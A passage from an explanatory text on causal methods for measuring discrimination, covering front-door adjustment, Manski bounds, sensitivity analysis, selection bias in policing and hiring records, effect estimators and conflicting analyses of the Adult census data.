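The observed gap is −10 points, of which region accounts for −6. The analyst can still find the total effect in two steps. Nothing confounds religion and the degree, so the records show directly that minority religion lowers the chance of a degree by 10 points. Region does confound the degree and the offer, but only by way of religion, so comparing people of the same religion shows that a degree raises the chance of an offer by 40 points. The total effect is −0.1 × 0.4 = −4 points. The general formula combines the same two steps:

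P(y | do(A=a)) = sum over m of P(m | a) × [sum over a' of P(y | a', m) × P(a')]

Here a' runs over both religions. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder*, list three conditions. The mediators must lie on every causal path from the attribute to the outcome, no back-door path from the attribute to the mediators may be open, and the attribute must block every back-door path from the mediators to the outcome. They also prove a version in which recorded variables, such as age, may affect the attribute, the mediators and the outcome, as long as the analyst holds those variables fixed.

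The first condition rules out a direct effect of the attribute. Suppose the third employer starts taking 10 points off for minority religion. The total effect is now −14 points, but the front-door formula still gives −4 because it includes only the effect that passes through the degree. An auditor who used it would be assuming that the employer does not discriminate directly. This is a serious drawback in discrimination cases, where, according to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the parties litigate the direct influence of sex or race on hiring. Front-door adjustment is more useful where the decision-maker demonstrably cannot see the attribute or anything that reveals it, other than the recorded mediators.

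Makhlouf and colleagues describe an algorithm, called ID, that finds such formulas automatically. Given a graph with its hidden common causes marked, it either returns a formula for the effect or establishes that none exists. Two teams independently proved in 2006 that it finds a formula whenever one exists.

### What the records show without assumptions about hidden causes

When the effect is not identified, the records still exclude some values. The economist Charles Manski derived the limits in 1990, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the derivation for an outcome with two values. It begins by splitting the applicants by their actual religion:

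P(Y_1=1) = P(Y=1 | A=1) × P(A=1) + P(Y_1=1 | A=0) × P(A=0)

The records contain everything on the right except P(Y_1=1 | A=0), the share of majority applicants who would have received an offer as members of the minority. Nobody observes this share, but it must lie between 0 and 1. For the first employer, the formula gives

P(Y_1=1) = 0.256 × 0.5 + (between 0 and 1) × 0.5, which lies between 0.128 and 0.628

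P(Y_0=1) = 0.504 × 0.5 + (between 0 and 1) × 0.5, which lies between 0.252 and 0.752

The total effect is therefore at least 0.128 − 0.752 = −62.4 points and at most 0.628 − 0.252 = +37.6 points.

Rearranging the terms gives the two limits in general:

lower limit = −[P(A=1, Y=0) + P(A=0, Y=1)]

upper limit = P(A=1, Y=1) + P(A=0, Y=0)

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the range is always 100 percentage points wide. The lower limit is never positive and the upper limit is never negative, so the range always includes zero. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) states both facts as part of Manski's theorem. Without further assumptions, no set of records, however large or lopsided, can prove that an attribute has any effect. If hidden causes may affect all three variables, adding the degree column doesn't narrow the range either.

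*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such limits uninformative but notes that they halve the range possible without data, which is −100 to +100 points. Assumptions about the direction of effects can narrow them further. If minority religion never helps anyone get an offer, the upper limit falls to zero. If the minority's hidden circumstances are on average no better than the majority's, so that people in the minority would get offers no more often than people in the majority if everyone had the same religion, the lower limit rises to −24.8 points. Both assumptions hold for the first employer, and together they leave a range from −24.8 to 0.

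The second assumption is easier to defend than the first for a group with a long history of poverty, and by itself it excludes any harm greater than the observed gap. The first assumption is a poor choice for an auditor who has to establish whether religion does harm, because it rules out in advance that religion does good.

### Ranges from a graph with hidden causes

A graph can narrow the range by ruling out some hidden links. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method that computes such ranges for the direct, indirect and confounded parts of a gap. A hidden cause could have any number of values, which would make the search endless, but the paper proves that when the recorded variables have finitely many values, a limited number of values for each hidden cause is enough to reproduce any model. For four yes-or-no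 variables linked by hidden causes, 17 values per hidden cause are enough. The method then draws thousands of models that fit the records, calculates the effect in each and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The outcome is a score above 5, and the mediators are the seriousness of the charge and the number of earlier offences. The ranges below are in percentage points, with signs arranged so that the three parts add up to the gap:

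| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct part | Indirect part | Confounded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American and other defendants | +25.4 | 0 | 0 | +23.5 to +27.7 |
| Defendants over and under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to +31.6 |
| Men and women | +6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to +16.6 | −12.8 to +15.2 |

Being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score, by an amount that could be trivial or enormous. The confounded part of the age result could raise or lower that chance. For sex, the ranges leave the direction of every part the graph allows undetermined.

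The narrow range for race follows from the graph, although it looks like the most precise finding. Rho and colleagues used an algorithm to infer the graph from statistical patterns in the data, then corrected it with background knowledge. The corrected graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect parts are zero by assumption and the confounded part must equal the observed gap. The remaining width of four points is sampling error. They interpret the range to mean that a defendant's chance of a high score would have been 23 to 27% higher if he had been African-American. This contradicts their graph, in which changing his race would not change his score.

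Plečko and Bareinboim draw the same case differently, with arrows from race to earlier offences and to the charge. Graphs that algorithms infer from data often differ in this way too. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three such algorithms on one set of US income data and found that paths relevant to fairness were present in some results and absent or unresolved in others. They warn that an institution can summarise a finding that depends on one graph as a flat statement that a protected attribute has no effect.

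Manski's limits contain every effect compatible with the records, whereas the 95% ranges leave out the most extreme models. The ranges also depend on the starting assumptions, which affect how many models of each kind the computer draws. More data reduce the sampling error but do not remove this dependence. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest values drawn.

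### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis starts from a finding and asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn it. The simplest version assumes one hidden disadvantage, U, which changes the chance of an offer by g in both religious groups. Let d be the difference between the share of the minority and the share of the majority that have the disadvantage. Then

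observed gap = total effect + g × d

For region in the hiring example, g is −18 points, counting the route through the degree, and d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Their product is the −10.8 points of confounding. An analyst who has never seen region can't calculate g or d, but can work out the total effect for a range of values:

| Excess share of the minority with the disadvantage (d) | Lowers offers by 10 points | Lowers offers by 18 points | Lowers offers by 40 points |
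|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | −22.8 | −21.2 | −16.8 |
| 40 points | −20.8 | −17.6 | −8.8 |
| 60 points | −18.8 | −14.0 | −0.8 |
| 80 points | −16.8 | −10.4 | +7.2 |

An unmeasured disadvantage spread as unevenly as region would have to lower offers by about 41 points, slightly more than a degree raises them, to explain the whole gap. Someone who denies that religion has any effect at this employer would have to name a plausible cause with an effect that large.

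For outcomes such as grades, researchers usually express the strength of a hidden cause as the share of the remaining variation it explains in the attribute and in the outcome. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) explains that if both shares are below a single number called the robustness value, the hidden cause cannot explain the effect away. The paper also describes benchmarking, in which researchers compare the hidden cause with recorded variables, because few people have a feel for what 10% of the remaining variation means.

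*Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (Ai, 2026) used this method for a disability, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Among 14,600 US students, those with a diagnosis had science and mathematics grades 0.67 standard deviations lower than those without. Ai attributed 0.14 of this gap to confounding by sex, race, family status and similar variables, and 0.53 to direct and indirect effects of ADHD. The robustness value was 14.2%. Sex was the recorded variable most strongly related to the diagnosis, explaining 1.7% of the remaining variation, and family socioeconomic status was the best predictor of grades, explaining 7.75%.

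The robustness value alone understates how much protection this finding has. In a linear regression, a hidden cause that explains a share p of the attribute and a share q of the outcome removes the effect only if

q × p / (1 − p) ≥ RV² / (1 − RV)

where RV is the robustness value. With RV = 0.142, the right-hand side is about 0.023. A hidden cause as closely related to ADHD as sex is could not reach this even if it explained all the remaining variation in grades. One that predicted grades as well as socioeconomic status does would have to explain about 23% of the variation in who has a diagnosis.

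How reassuring the benchmark is still depends on which hidden causes are likely. Ai had no measure of the students' grades before ninth grade, and poor grades in those years may have led parents or teachers to seek a diagnosis. Earlier grades could predict later ones far better than family status does, so the benchmark is reassuring only if earlier grades had little influence on who was diagnosed. Several weak hidden causes can also have the combined effect of a strong one.

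The method doesn't detect every mistake in the graph either. Ai adjusted for students' interest in science and their educational ambitions in ninth grade. ADHD begins in childhood, so it may already have affected both. They would then be mediators, and even a high robustness value would not correct the mistake of adjusting for them.

Ai also measured how well suited to science students thought they were. The gap on this measure was only 0.07 standard deviations and the robustness value was close to zero, so even a very weak hidden cause could account for the estimated effect.

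A sensitivity analysis without a benchmark is much harder to interpret. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, studied 1,000 German loan applicants and estimated that sex directly changed a model's decision for 20.4% of them. They then added an artificial hidden cause at strengths up to 1.5, and the lower end of their interval never fell below 17.2%. But they did not compare 1.5 with the strength of any recorded variable, so a reader cannot tell whether a hidden cause such as family wealth would be stronger than the ones they tried.

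## When the data cover only people who were selected

A dataset can be missing people as well as variables. An employer has no records of people who never applied, and a court has no records of people the police let go. If a sensitive attribute affects who is included, the data can show a gap between groups even when the attribute is assigned at random and has no effect on the outcome. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that the protected attribute almost always affects who is in such a dataset.

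### A strength test that treats both sexes alike

Take an invented fire brigade in a town with 200 men and 200 women. Half of each sex is strong, and the brigade's entrance test passes everyone who is strong and fails everyone else. All the men apply, as do all the strong women, but only half of the other women do:

| Group | People in town | Applicants | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong men | 100 | 100 | 100 |
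| Other men | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Strong women | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Other women | 100 | 50 | 0 |

Among the applicants, 50% of the men and 66.7% of the women pass, an observed gap of 16.7 points in the women's favour. If everyone in town took the test, half of each sex would pass, so the total effect of sex is zero.

Nothing causes sex in this example, so there is no back-door path to block. The gap comes from a different path:

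sex → application ← strength → result

Application is a collider on this path. The brigade's file contains only applicants, so any analysis of it conditions on application. Female applicants are stronger on average than male ones because some of the weaker women did not apply. For an attribute without causes, the truncated factorisation formula gives P(y | do(A=a)) = P(y | a). But the file can only be used to estimate P(y | a, S=1), where S=1 means that a person is in the data.

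Selection can also hide discrimination. If the testers failed a quarter of the strong women because of their sex, 75 of the 150 female applicants would pass, which is 50%, the same rate as for the men.

The distortion depends on how much more likely strong people are to apply than others, and whether this differs by sex. Here strong women are twice as likely to apply as other women, while strong men are no more likely to apply than other men. A shortage of female applicants does not create the distortion by itself. If half of the strong women and half of the other women applied, 50 out of 100 would pass and the gap would disappear.

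An auditor can undo the distortion if the file records strength (X) and a survey of the town shows how common it is:

P(y | do(A=a)) = sum over x of P(y | a, x, S=1) × P(x)

This gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50% for both sexes. The calculation works because sex does not affect strength in the example and nothing else links application to the result. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) distinguishes cases like this, where the analyst only has to correct for selection, from cases where the analyst must also adjust for confounders.

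### What a model of the applicants assumes

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning often fit a causal model to data of this kind. They usually draw the sensitive attribute without incoming arrows and assume independent disturbances. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) show in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that these two assumptions together imply ignorability, which researchers normally expect only in a randomised trial.

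Let X now stand for all the recorded facts about a person other than the attribute, and X_a for the values those facts would have if the attribute were a. In the hiring example, religion was ignorable among people from the same region because region was its only parent and the disturbances were independent. If an attribute has no parents, we don't need to group people this way, so in the model X_a is independent of A among everyone in the file.

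One example from Fawkes and colleagues is a dataset of US law students with their sex, race, college grades and scores on the law school admission test. Ignorability implies that if the men in the data had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the test, and their results would look just like those of the actual women. Fawkes and colleagues doubt this, because some of these men might have been deterred from a legal career as women. If they had been women in the 1950s, most of them would probably not have gone to college at all.

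Assuming ignorability can also lead to unfair treatment. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who applies to law school despite it is probably exceptional and, without the disability, would have done better than most other applicants. A model that assumes ignorability instead predicts that, without the disability, this person would have resembled an average applicant.

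In the whole population, ignorability is much more plausible for sex, because sex is assigned almost at random at conception. Fawkes and colleagues therefore start from a true model of the population in which ignorability holds. The model has blank values for people who, for example, have no college grades. They leave out race because it is associated with family education, wealth and neighbourhood from birth, so ignorability would fail even without selection.

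They then prove that a model with independent disturbances and an uncaused attribute can get the counterfactuals right for the selected people if and only if

X_a is independent of A given S=1, for every value a

They call this ignorability under selection. It is equivalent to a condition on how people get into the data. Let S_a' say whether a person would be in the data if their attribute were a' instead of a. Then for every combination of facts x that occurs among people with attribute a,

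P(S=1 | X=x, A=a) / P(S=1 | A=a) = P(S_a'=1 | X=x, A=a) / P(S=1 | A=a')

Each side of the condition divides a person's chance of being in the data by the average for one sex. The brigade's file violates the condition because the two sides differ for a strong woman. She is certain to apply and the women's average is 75%, so her ratio is 1.33. If she were a man, she would also be certain to apply, but the men's average is 100%, so her ratio would be 1.

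Fawkes and colleagues list three circumstances in which an analyst could justify the assumption:

1. The data cover the whole population, as a census does.
2. Selection does not depend on the recorded facts in a way that opens a path between the attribute and X_a. A random sample meets this requirement, even if it deliberately includes more women than men.
3. Selection does open such a path, but its effects cancel out exactly.

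The third is hard to defend because it violates faithfulness, the assumption that independences in the data come from the graph's structure and not from a numerical coincidence. The law school data fit none of the three, since they cover a small part of the population, the chance of applying depends on grades and test scores, and nothing suggests an exact cancellation.

### An inequality that can expose the problem

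Analysts can sometimes show from data that ignorability under selection fails. If it holds, then

P(X_a=x | A=a, S=1) = P(X_a=x | A=a', S=1)

Bayes' rule turns each side into a product divided by a selection rate:

P(S=1 | X_a=x, A=a) × P(X_a=x | A=a) / P(S=1 | A=a) = P(S=1 | X_a=x, A=a') × P(X_a=x | A=a') / P(S=1 | A=a')

In the whole population X_a is independent of A, so P(X_a=x | A=a) equals P(X_a=x | A=a') and cancels. For people who actually have attribute a, X_a is simply X. The first factor on the right is a probability and can't exceed 1, which leaves

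P(S=1 | X=x, A=a) ≤ P(S=1 | A=a) / P(S=1 | A=a')

The analyst may not know the two selection rates, but another use of Bayes' rule expresses their ratio through the share of each group in the data and in the population:

P(S=1 | A=a) / P(S=1 | A=a') = [P(A=a | S=1) × P(A=a')] / [P(A=a' | S=1) × P(A=a)]

If people with attribute a and some combination of facts x have a higher chance of being in the data than this ratio, ignorability under selection is false. For the fire brigade, the ratio for women is 0.75, but strong women apply with probability 1, so the assumption fails.

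Fawkes and colleagues calculate the threshold for women in three datasets that researchers often use to test fairness methods:

| Dataset | Women in the data | Women in the population | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | 33% | 51% | 0.475 |
| Law school | 44% | 50% | 0.753 |
| German Credit | 31% | 52% | 0.421 |

The law school figure comes from the paper's main results. The population shares in its appendix give 0.789 instead, but this difference does not affect the argument.

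The Adult data exceed their threshold. They contain 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database, and the compilers kept every record that met fixed rules, such as positive working hours and earnings of more than $100 a year, and no others. A woman with such a record therefore had a selection probability of 1, well above 0.475. For ignorability to hold, men who would have had the same record had they been women would need a selection probability of about 2.1, which is impossible.

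Fewer women than men had paid work, so some of the men in the data would have been missing from it if they had been born female. We therefore can't treat the income gap between men and women in the data as the total effect of sex, even though nothing confounds sex at conception.

Fawkes and colleagues show a violation only for the Adult dataset. They stress that a dataset can satisfy the inequality and still violate ignorability under selection, so passing the test is not evidence that the model is right.

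A wrong model of the applicants can also mislead people who build prediction systems. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues defined a prediction as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different. Fawkes and colleagues prove that under a model with independent disturbances and an attribute that nothing else in the model causes, such predictions must have the same distribution for both groups in the data. In the fire brigade example, a predictor that uses strength to predict the test result is fair by Kusner's definition, because sex does not affect strength. But the predictor predicts success for 66.7% of the female applicants and 50% of the male ones, so an analyst with the wrong model would reject it as unfair.

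One response is to ask only what would happen if an applicant's sex were different at the moment of application. Their past grades would stay the same, so a model that passes the effect of sex through grades would estimate a different effect. Researchers who study police and court records disagree over a similar choice of timing.

### Stops that would not have happened

Police records usually contain only the people officers decided to stop. Suppose officers see 200 minority and 200 white civilians, and in each group 100 are committing an assault and 100 are jaywalking. The officers stop everyone who commits an assault, but they stop only the minority jaywalkers. They use force in 40% of assault stops and 10% of jaywalking stops, regardless of race.

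Officers used force against ten minority jaywalkers who would not have been stopped if they had been white. Yet officers appear to treat white civilians more harshly, because the records show force in 40 of 100 white stops (40%) and 50 of 200 minority stops (25%).

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, analyse this problem. Their unit of study is an encounter, meaning that an officer sees a civilian, and they imagine replacing the civilian with someone of another race in the same circumstances. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. The effect of race on the use of force, averaged over the minority stops, is then

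observed gap + ρ × (rate of force in white stops)

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the effect is −15 + 0.5 × 40 = +5 percentage points, or ten of the 200 people who were stopped.

The correction requires that the records include all uses of force and that officers never stop a white civilian whom they would not have stopped had that person belonged to the minority. It also requires race to be as good as random among encounters in the same recorded circumstances. Knox and colleagues argue that selection distorts the results even if this last assumption is true, and they do not insist that it is.

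They applied their method to about 5 million pedestrian stops by the New York police between 2003 and 2013, reanalysing work by the economist Roland Fryer:

| Quantity | If no stops were discriminatory | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic civilians whom police handcuffed because of race | about 10,000 | about 56,000 |
| Cases in which police laid hands on such civilians because of race | about 75,000 | about 307,000 |
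| Share of all force against these groups that was discriminatory | 10% | 39% |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 encounters with Black civilians | 3.9 | at least 15.5 |

The corrected figures depend heavily on ρ, which cannot be determined from the stop records alone. Knox and colleagues derived a value of 0.32 for Black civilians from an earlier study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, who compared the number of stops with earlier arrests in each group. In a second study, searches for a suspected crime succeeded in 3.8% of stops of white people and 2.5% of comparable stops of Black people. If the stops that officers would have made anyway succeeded equally often for both groups, at least 34% of the stops of Black people were discriminatory. The two estimates are close, but both come from records that police produced.

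Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that one table in the original article used 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black civilians. The error changes some of the ranges slightly, but the figure of 15.5 matches the intended value.

Selection can also make police look more biased than they are. When Knox and colleagues consider bias in the decision to use force separately from bias in the stop, they assume that force is no more likely in discriminatory stops than in others. This assumption fails if the officers who make discriminatory stops are also the most violent. Suppose calm officers see 100 civilians of each race, stop them all and use force on 10%. Aggressive officers see another 100 of each race, stop only the minority civilians and use force on 40% of them, as they would on anyone they stopped. The recorded rate of force is then 25% in minority stops and 10% in white ones,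 although no officer considers race when deciding whether to use force.

Better data would make some of these assumptions unnecessary. If researchers knew how many people of each race officers saw, they could multiply the rate of force among stopped people by the rate of stops for each race, then subtract one result from the other. In the jaywalking example, this gives 25% × 100% − 40% × 50% = 5 percentage points. Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to count passing drivers and link them to police records. Researchers would still have to account for differences in what the drivers were doing.

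### A later decision by someone else

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied that selection need not prevent researchers from measuring discrimination at a later stage. In their main example, police arrest someone, and a prosecutor then reads the file and decides whether to charge them. The officer perceives the person's race before the arrest and the prosecutor perceives it afterwards, so the officer's perception can affect the arrest but the prosecutor's cannot.

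The two perceptions can differ in principle, for instance if someone changed the description of race in the arrest report. Perceptions sometimes differ between officers too. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) reports that police in Arizona, Colorado and Texas recorded different races at different stops for 9% of the drivers they stopped more than once.

Let R be the race that the prosecutor perceives, X the other contents of the file, and S=1 an arrest. Gaebler and colleagues require subset ignorability: among arrested people with the same X, the decision that a prosecutor would make for each perceived race is independent of R. Both races must also occur in every stratum of X. The effect is then the difference between R=1 and R=0 in

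sum over x of P(y | R=r, x, S=1) × P(x | S=1)

This is back-door adjustment within the arrested group. It does not require the arrests to be fair, or the researcher to know why officers made them. Its assumptions are also weaker than the set Knox and colleagues consider for the same kind of effect.

Gaebler and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data in which both arrests and police reports were discriminatory. They recovered the correct effect in all 25 settings when they adjusted for criminal history and the police report, the two things besides race that prosecutors used. They underestimated discrimination every time they left out the report.

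They then examined felony arrests between 2013 and 2019 in a large US county. Among 25,918 cases with Black or white suspects, prosecutors charged Black suspects 0.8 percentage points less often than similar white suspects (95% interval −1.8 to +0.2). Among 34,871 cases, prosecutors charged men 2.5 percentage points more often than similar women (interval 1.4 to 3.7).

The intervals do not account for errors from missing information, such as forensic evidence. A hidden factor as influential as criminal history could not reverse the sign of either estimate, but one as influential as the alleged offence could reverse the sign of the estimate for race. An extreme hidden factor, as influential as everything in the file except the offence, could raise the race estimate above 13 points. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that race and gender had limited effects on charging. This is reasonable if the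 files contain nearly everything prosecutors relied on, but the data can't establish that they do.

### Where the two sides disagree

*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) objects that subset ignorability would usually require a coincidence. Even if race were random at the start of each encounter, officers' average potential use of force would have to be the same for the minority and white civilians they stopped. In the jaywalking example, officers would have to use force as often against jaywalkers as against people who commit assault. If the groups also differed before the encounter, the error from those differences would have to exactly cancel the error from selection.

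They acknowledge that no coincidence is needed if the first decision is not discriminatory, or if no unrecorded factor affects both decisions. They consider the second condition implausible for police violence, because the same officer's suspicion can lead to both the stop and the use of force. Gaebler and colleagues also describe cases with a single decision-maker, particularly police use of force, as difficult.

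The objection is weaker when prosecutors see only a written file. If researchers have the same file, they can control for everything that could link the arrest to the charge, and subset ignorability follows from the graph. The problem would return if a prosecutor also talked to the arresting officer.

The two approaches answer different questions:

| | Knox and colleagues | Gaebler and colleagues |
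|---|---|---|
| Question | How much force did civilians experience because of their race, including through discriminatory stops? | Would prosecutors have treated arrested people differently if they had perceived another race? |
| When race changes | When the officer first sees the civilian | After the arrest, before the charging decision |
| Main missing information | Encounters that did not lead to a stop | Anything prosecutors used that is not in the data |

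Both answers can be right about the same events. In the jaywalking example, race caused ten uses of force, yet it made no difference to whether officers used force against people stopped for assault. The records can't show how officers would treat white jaywalkers after a stop, because the officers never stop any.

When files omit what an officer saw, search results offer another kind of evidence. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) counts it as a sign of discrimination when police search one group more often after a stop but find contraband on its members less often. Of 56 Californian agencies, 33 showed this pattern for Black people and 32 for Hispanic people, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The test covers only searches of people police had already stopped, so it does not show whether the stops were fair.

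Equal treatment at a later stage can also pass on an earlier disparity. Gaebler and colleagues looked separately at 1,637 drug possession cases. The charging rates for Black and white suspects were nearly identical. Of the 748 people prosecutors charged, 62% were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's population.

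## From formula to estimate: what real data have shown

The invented employers' files contain exact probabilities, such as the 40% of minority applicants from the richer region who get an offer in the hiring example, so applying the back-door formula takes only arithmetic. In real files, chance affects every rate, and an analyst who adjusts for ten yes-or-no confounders must divide the records among 1,024 strata. Analysts therefore need an estimator, which is a rule for calculating the effect from a limited number of records. Several estimators follow from the back-door formula, and they fail in different ways.

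### Four estimators for one formula

The simplest estimator takes the share of applicants of each religion who receive offers in each stratum, then averages over the strata. For the hiring example, this gives an estimate of −14 points. If the 1,000 applicants are a sample from a larger pool, the 95% interval runs from about −21 to −7 points. The method works well with two regions, but with 1,024 strata, most would contain one applicant or none.

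Outcome regression replaces the separate rates with a model g(a, c) that predicts the chance of an offer from religion and the confounders. The analyst predicts an outcome for each of the n people with religion set to a, whatever their actual religion, and averages the predictions:

estimate for do(A=a) = (1/n) × sum over all people i of g(a, c_i)

*Evaluating treatment effectiveness under model misspecification* gives the same expression for medical treatments. In the hiring example, the model is g(a, c) = 0.54 − 0.14a − 0.18c, and the averages are 0.31 and 0.45. A model like this can handle many confounders because it uses data from other strata to estimate each one. It will also produce a prediction for a stratum with no minority applicants, and nothing in the output will show that this prediction depends entirely on the model's assumed form.

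Weighting uses the division form of the truncated factorisation formula, with an estimate e(a | c) in place of the known chance that someone with confounders c has religion a. For a=1, statisticians call this chance the propensity score. The estimator needs no model of job offers:

estimate for do(A=a) = (1/n) × sum over people i with religion a of y_i / e(a | c_i)

With the weights of 5 and 1.25 from the hiring example, it again gives 31% and 45%.

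A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from the regression's predictions and uses the weights to correct them by the errors the regression makes on people who actually have religion a:

estimate for do(A=a) = (1/n) × sum over all people i of g(a, c_i) + (1/n) × sum over people i with religion a of [y_i − g(a, c_i)] / e(a | c_i)

Suppose a regression wrongly ignores region and predicts a 25.6% chance of an offer for every minority applicant. In the richer region, it predicts 25.6 offers for the 100 minority applicants, who actually get 40. In the poorer region, it predicts 102.4 offers for 400 applicants, who get 88. The errors, actual minus predicted, are +14.4 and −14.4 offers. Multiplying them by the correct weights gives 14.4 × 5 = 72 and −14.4 × 1.25 = −18. Together these add 54 offers per 1,000 people, which raises the estimate from 25.6% to the correct 31%.

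If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the errors add up to zero within each region, so the wrong weights do no harm. The estimate fails only when both models are wrong:

| Regression | Weights | Minority | Majority | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses region | Use region | 31% | 45% | −14 points |
| Ignores region | Use region | 31% | 45% | −14 points |
| Uses region | Ignore region | 31% | 45% | −14 points |
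| Ignores region | Ignore region | 25.6% | 50.4% | −24.8 points |

Ai used an estimator of this kind in the study of ADHD and school grades, with machine learning for both models. Flexible models can fit noise in their training data, so Ai also used cross-fitting, which means fitting the models on one part of the data and applying them to another.

Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model of the right variables. If region is missing from the file, both models are wrong. If the analyst mistakes a mediator for a confounder, the estimate will be wrong even if both models fit perfectly.

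### Strata with almost nobody to compare

All four estimators require people with each value of the attribute in every stratum, a condition called positivity. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, distinguish structural from random violations of it. In a structural violation, the groups differ systematically, so a larger sample won't provide the missing people. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the example of people born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy. In a random violation, the combination exists in the population but is rare or absent in the sample by chance.

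Near-violations of positivity make estimates unstable because a few people get very large weights. If only five of the 500 applicants from the richer region belonged to the minority, changing one of their offers to a rejection would lower the estimated offer rate for the whole pool under do(A=1) by 10 percentage points.

Analysts can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. They can also trim the data by dropping everyone whose propensity score is too close to 0 or 1. A third option is overlap weighting, which gives most weight to strata where both groups are common. Liu and colleagues describe trimming and overlap weighting with one formula:

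weighted effect = [sum over c of h(c) × P(c) × (effect in stratum c)] / [sum over c of h(c) × P(c)]

The ordinary total effect has h(c) = 1 everywhere. Trimming sets h(c) to 0 in the strata it drops. Overlap weighting sets h(c) to the propensity score times one minus the propensity score. If the minority share is 1% in the richer region and 80% in the poorer one, this product is 0.0099 in the richer region and 0.16 in the poorer one, so the richer region's weight falls from 50% to about 6%. If minority religion lowered the chance of an offer by 30 points in the richer region and 14 points in the poorer one, the ordinary average would be −22 points and the overlap-weighted average about −15, each correct for a different population.

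This problem affects research on pay. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (2021) compares employed women with men who have the same recorded wage determinants, and calls the lack of comparable men particularly serious. The choice of estimator and the handling of women with no comparable men significantly changed the estimate of the unexplained pay gap. That gap is not the total effect of sex, because sex can also affect pay through education and occupation.

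### One census file, two opposite findings

Berarducci and colleagues used FairMind, their software for automatic fairness analysis, to analyse a revised version of the Adult census file, which records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The user sorts the variables into confounders and mediators according to the standard fairness model, the software calculates the effects, and a language model writes a report. The instructions require the language model to identify which component mainly drives the gap, but not to question how the user sorted the variables.

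They analysed the effect of sex on income twice. The numbers below are percentage points of difference in the chance of a low income, and positive numbers mean that women do worse:

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship status, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Observed gap | about 19 | 17.36 |
| Direct effect | about 16 | −0.51 |
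| Total effect | between about 16 and 19 | 0.53 |
| Confounded part | at most about 3 | 16.83 |

Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the first analysis that the gap is mainly causal. They conclude from the second that the total effect is marginal, "demonstrating no substantial discrimination", and suggest more tentatively that the gap is mostly due to confounding by relationship status. The two analyses concern the same people and the same question, so at least one graph must be wrong.

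*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the true causal graph is unknown for Adult and two other standard datasets, and uses graphs from earlier research. The order of events still rules out some arrows. *D-BIAS* (2022), which describes a tool for finding bias in data, points out that sex is assigned at birth and so can't be an effect of a later event such as marriage.

The same reasoning applies to education. *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery* (2025) draws a path from sex through education and occupation to income, which makes education a mediator. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) finds a direct statistical dependency between sex and education in the Adult data. A dependency alone doesn't show which way the arrow points, but sex is determined almost at random at conception, before any schooling.

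The first result therefore depends most on the direction of the arrow between sex and education, although reversing it makes little difference here because the confounded part is at most about 3 points. If education were a mediator and no confounders remained, the total effect would be the whole observed gap of about 19 points. This would still not be the effect of sex among all Americans, because the file leaves out people without paid work.

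### Husbands, wives and empty cells

Relationship status is a much worse choice of confounder because its categories include "husband" and "wife", which usually indicate the person's sex. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, counts 19,716 husbands in the standard version of the data, of whom 100.0% are men after rounding, and 2,331 wives, of whom 99.9% are women. Together they make up 45% of the 48,842 records.

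FairMind draws an arrow from each confounder to the protected attribute, so the second analysis treats relationship status, such as being a husband, as a cause of sex. In the *IncomeSCM* (2024) graph, sex instead has no causes, and relationship status comes after marital status. In their own analysis of race, Berarducci and colleagues list relationship status as a mediator.

The label also makes positivity fail. Averaging over relationship status requires the probability of a low income among female husbands, which no larger survey could supply because "husband" meant a married man. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* advises including only the variables needed to control confounding or collider bias in the propensity score model. Following that advice here would leave out relationship status, which the back-door criterion already excludes because it is a consequence of sex,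 and the empty strata would disappear.

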